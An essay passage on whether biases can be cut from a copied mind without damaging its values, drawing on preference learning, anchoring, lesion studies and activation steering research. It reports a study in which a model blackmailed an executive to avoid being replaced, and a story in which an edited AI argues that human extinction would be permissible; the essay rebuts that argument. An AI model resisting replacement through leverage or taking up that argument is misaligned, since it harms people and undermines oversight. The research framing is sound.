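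An engineer with an emulation could examine its workings as well as its behaviour, but *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever* shows why this might not be enough to determine its values. The essay describes an agent whose whole program is to press one button until an outsider presses a switch, then press a second button until the outsider presses the switch again, and so on. This program fits several interpretations. The agent may want to press the first button, in which case the switch resembles forced brain surgery. It may want to press the second, in which case the switch frees it from tiresome obligations. Or the switch may change which button it enjoys pressing.

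One reader objected that this agent is less like a person than a thermostat is, and another asked what his retractable pen values. These are fair objections to the example, since the agent does no planning. A brain has more internal structure, but even with a complete wiring diagram showing which modules send signals to which, an engineer still has to decide which to call "beliefs" and which to call "preferences". Her labels matter a great deal if she cuts modules because she has labelled them biases.

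Mindermann and Armstrong conclude that anyone who separates goals from mistakes relies on "normative assumptions", which observation can't supply. In *Learning human preferences*, Armstrong (2020) considers how many of these assumptions a machine would need. In his optimistic scenario, people label a few examples, such as "anchoring is a bias" and "people are at least weakly rational". These examples define "preference" well enough for the machine to learn the rest from psychology papers and novels.

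In Armstrong's pessimistic scenario, the brain uses the same machinery for biases and preferences, so a few examples don't separate them. The moral concern for purity, for instance, reuses part of the emotion of disgust. Armstrong thinks anchoring is formally very close to a taste, since paying more for chocolate after seeing a high number differs little in form from paying more for it when it is cold outside. Reading more psychology wouldn't help a machine that took each paper only as evidence of what psychologists write.

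A reader suggested comparing what people do with what they approve of. Someone who approves of saving but keeps spending may have a bias towards the present. Approval is a useful second source of evidence, but someone has to decide which to trust when it conflicts with behaviour, and people sometimes approve of things mainly because doing so looks good.

Language models give some support to the optimistic scenario, because they have learned to use words like "bias" and "preference" much as people do. But they learned this from human writing, so the assumptions still come from people and don't give an engineer a standard independent of human judgment.

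### Biases that save time

Some apparent mistakes may be good uses of a slow brain. The psychologists Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths developed resource-rational analysis, which looks for the procedure h, among those a brain can run, with the highest

E[utility of the result − cost of running h]

and then compares it with what people do.

Anchoring is an example. Suppose a person's first guess at a price is $40 too low, and each dollar of error costs her a dollar. Each step of thought halves the error but takes effort she would pay $3 to avoid.

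| Steps of thought | Remaining error | Cost of thinking | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $40 | $0 | $40 |
| 1 | $20 | $3 | $23 |
| 2 | $10 | $6 | $16 |
| 3 | $5 | $9 | $14 |
| 4 | $2.50 | $12 | $14.50 |

Someone whose first guess was too low should stop adjusting it after three steps, when her estimate is still $5 too low. Someone whose first guess was $40 too high should stop when his is $5 too high. Their answers differ by $10 because they started from different guesses. This is the anchoring bias, even though neither of them could have done better.

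If an engineer forced the copy to keep thinking until the error disappeared, the copy would be worse off. If she instead ran it on hardware that cut the cost of a step to 10 cents, the best number of steps would rise to eight and the error would fall to about 16 cents. She wouldn't have to remove anything, as long as the copy adjusted its effort to the new cost.

People seem to adjust this way. In experiments that Lieder, Griffiths and colleagues published in 2018, people moved further from their starting point when the penalty for errors was higher, and less far when the penalty for taking time was higher.

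The method's weakness is that the researcher chooses how heavily to penalise computation and which procedures to consider. With enough freedom, she could make almost any behaviour seem optimal, much as a planner that always gives the drug fits any reward. Mindermann and Armstrong add that an explanation based on our ancestors' environment assumes that human goals roughly match what evolution optimises for, which they say is certainly false. Resource-rational analysis is therefore more useful for finding reasons to keep a part of human reasoning than for showing which parts engineers can safely remove.

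### What brain damage removes

Injuries and strokes sometimes remove part of a person's emotional responses and leave most of the intellect intact. The best-known evidence comes from the Iowa gambling task, which Antoine Bechara, Antonio Damasio and colleagues introduced in 1994. The player picks 100 cards, one at a time, from four decks.

| Decks | Win on each card | Losses in ten cards | Net result of ten cards |
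|---|---|---|---|
| Two bad decks | $100 | $1,250 | −$250 |
| Two good decks | $50 | $250 | +$250 |

Healthy people usually come to prefer the good decks. Patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, an area low in the middle of the frontal lobes, kept preferring the bad ones, even though many of these patients had normal intelligence and memory.

In 1997 the same group compared ten healthy people with six such patients. The healthy people began to sweat slightly before they reached for a bad deck, often before they could explain what was wrong with it. The patients never sweated in anticipation. Three patients worked out which decks were bad but still chose badly, while three healthy people chose well without ever working it out. Damasio concluded that good decisions depend on bodily feelings that mark some options as dangerous.

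Later experiments weakened this conclusion. In 2004 Tiago Maia and James McClelland asked healthy players more detailed questions and found that those who chose well could usually say which decks were better. In 2005 Lesley Fellows and Martha Farah pointed out that the bad decks start with a run of wins, so a player learns to like them and then has to change her mind. When they reordered the cards so that the losses came early, the patients did about as well as healthy people. The patients may have lost the ability to reverse a first impression, which isn't specific to emotion.

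In a different game, people with damage to brain areas involved in emotion even did better than healthy people. In a 2005 experiment by Baba Shiv and colleagues, players in each of 20 rounds could keep a dollar or bet it on a coin toss that returned $2.50 or nothing. Betting every time earns $25 on average, compared with $20 for never betting. The patients bet in 84% of rounds and healthy people in 58%, partly because healthy people grew cautious after losing. The patients finished with an average of $25.70, compared with $22.80 for healthy people. Fear of loss therefore hurt players in this game, although it presumably helps when the odds are bad.

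Damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex does not make people calm and calculating. In 2007 Michael Koenigs and Daniel Tranel found that patients with this damage were more likely than others to reject an unfair share of some money, even though rejecting it left them with nothing.

Pain asymbolia, in which people feel pain but don't mind it, is a closer match to removing a single attitude. In 1988, Marcelo Berthier and colleagues described six patients who could recognise painful stimuli but didn't pull away normally or react properly to threats. These case reports support the claim that minding pain helps people protect themselves, whether or not it helps them solve problems. That is narrower than the claim Jessica Taylor based on the condition. The patients also had brain damage that could have affected other abilities.

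A brain lesion is a crude way to remove a function, because it also destroys nearby tissue and cuts connections to distant areas. Evidence from lesions makes it doubtful that an engineer could delete a region responsible for emotion and keep the rest. It is less informative about precise edits to software, which the engineer could test and undo.

### A purified moralist

Taylor imagined a precise edit of this kind in a 2023 short story. Janet and Derek work for a company whose AI system predicts human text. Derek suspects that the system predicts people best by treating them as distorted versions of an ideal reasoner with ideal ethics. He finds the internal concepts that correspond to reason and morality, strengthens them, and reduces the distortion between them and the system's output. Janet then questions the modified system, which gives roughly the following argument.

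1. The orthogonality thesis is about which outcomes an agent wants. Morality limits how an agent may pursue any outcome, because it must be able to will that everyone act on the same principle, as Kant held.
2. Agents that accept this limit can coordinate and find out the truth together, so they gain influence.
3. Humans routinely break even their own laws, because of their biology, their upbringing and poor planning.
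4. Moral agents may limit the power of those who don't cooperate, and this would include most humans.
5. AI systems could then outcompete people for work and buy up their land. If people starved as a result, nobody would have murdered them, so human extinction might be permissible.

Derek builds a second version to criticise the first. The second version objects that a consistency test allows horrible aims, as long as the agent would let everyone pursue them. It also argues that people can't have a duty to be more consistent than their brains allow, and that justice needs mercy. It objects that depriving people of land and a living may be theft, or even genocide, whether or not anyone is killed directly. It adds that strengthening a concept labelled "morality" doesn't guarantee that the concept corresponds to morality. Finally, it argues that even if the AI were more moral than humans, people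 would have to defend their own values to bargain honestly with anyone.

Janet is relieved, but she notices that these criticisms don't form a rival theory. They don't need to, since one false premise is enough to defeat the argument. The fourth step is the weakest because it moves from "humans are inconsistent" to "humans may lose control of their future" without showing that inconsistent people forfeit their rights.

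Other readers pointed out further gaps. One noted that Kant also required people never to treat anyone merely as a means, and that an agent could check this by going through a list of everyone it affected. The purified model's arguments are based on universal laws and include almost nothing about this requirement, which would count heavily against letting people starve. Another reader observed that an argument can persuade everyone and still be wrong. A third thought the model lacked empathy. Taylor answered that knowing what others feel isn't enough for morality, since predators often know what their prey is feeling. That is true, but the reader could reply that empathy also includes caring about what others feel.

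Another reader noted that a self-consistent system of rules, such as strict libertarianism, can forbid killing and stealing without giving anyone a reason to look after people. That reason has to come from other values. In the story, Derek's method would treat a special concern for human beings as a distortion. Yet most people who reject the model's conclusion do so because they are more confident that human extinction would be terrible than that the premises are true. Their concern for people is part of their evidence, and an engineer who removed it would also remove their best way of noticing that the argument had gone wrong.

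### Strengthening and weakening traits in language models

Researchers can now do a modest version of what Derek did. A language model represents each piece of text internally as a long list of numbers, x. To find a direction v for a trait, researchers average these numbers over text that shows the trait and subtract the average over text that doesn't. They can then strengthen or weaken the trait while the model runs by replacing x with

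x + αv

where α is positive to strengthen it and negative to weaken it.

Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, found directions in Claude Sonnet 4.5's activations for 171 emotion words, using 1,200 short stories for each. The directions affected the model's choices. Adding the "blissful" direction while the model read about an activity raised its preference for that activity by 212 points on a scale like the one used to rank chess players, and adding the "hostile" direction lowered it by 303.

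Anthropic's summary *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026) describes tests in which the model learned that it was about to be replaced and that the executive responsible was having an affair. An early version of the model blackmailed him 22% of the time. Strengthening the model's concept of "desperate" raised the rate, and strengthening "calm" lowered it. Weakening "nervous" also raised it. Nervousness apparently held the model back from blackmail, though it would be an obvious thing to cut from a copied mind because it seems only to slow a person down. Strengthening "angry" a little led to more blackmail, but strengthening it a lot led the model to tell the whole company about the affair, which threw away its leverage.

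These experiments don't show that the model feels anything. *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (2026) questions whether such patterns serve the functions that emotions serve in living things. Sofroniew and colleagues found that the directions mostly track whatever emotion is relevant to the current passage, and they found no lasting mood in the model's activity. But the effect on behaviour matters to an engineer deciding what to cut, whether or not the model feels anything.

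In another experiment, weakening a moral trait improved performance. In *Value Entanglement*, Cho, Li and Leshinskaya (2026) asked models to rate how grammatical sentences were, from −10 to 10. Qwen2.5 7B gave −3.77 to a grammatical sentence about abandoning one's children and 9.29 to one about paying for clean water. Across 68 sentences, its grammar and morality ratings had a correlation of 0.46, compared with 0.05 for people. Several models also rated objects as worth less if they appeared in a description of something harmful.

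Interfering with the moral direction made the ratings of grammar and price more accurate, so moral judgment was noise in those tasks, but it also made the models worse at judging morality. Subtracting the moral component from x once had no reliable effect, so Cho and colleagues subtracted it twice, which reverses the component instead of removing it.

Other experiments found that traits with separate names often move together:

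- In *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* (2026), directions for five supposedly different traits of an agent all mainly changed how independently the model acted. An engineer who wanted only one of them would also get a model that deferred to people less, or more.
- *Scenario-based Probing and Steering Cultural Values in Large Language Models* (2026) used two scales on which researchers compare the values of different countries. With one method, each unit of intended movement along one scale also moved a model by 0.56 to 0.71 units along the other. The scales are correlated among real countries too, at 0.47, so the models may have learned this connection from people.
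- *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) found that combining two traits could weaken them, but only when neither was already natural to the model. It concludes that sliders are a poor metaphor for traits.

Side effects on capability seem to be smaller. *PERSONA* (2026) reports that changing a model's personality did little harm on a broad test of knowledge, but its method barely changed the personality during that test. *SteeringSafety* (2025) provides better evidence, because it compared several methods on three models. Reasoning hardly changed. Whatever the researchers were trying to change, the side effects were largest on social behaviour and moral judgment, at more than 10% in one model and about 5% in the other two. For example, making models less likely to refuse requests also made them more sycophantic.

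This pattern counts against plans to purify a copied mind by checking that it still solves problems. In these models, an edit could leave reasoning almost untouched and still change how the model treated people, and tests of problem-solving would not have detected that change.
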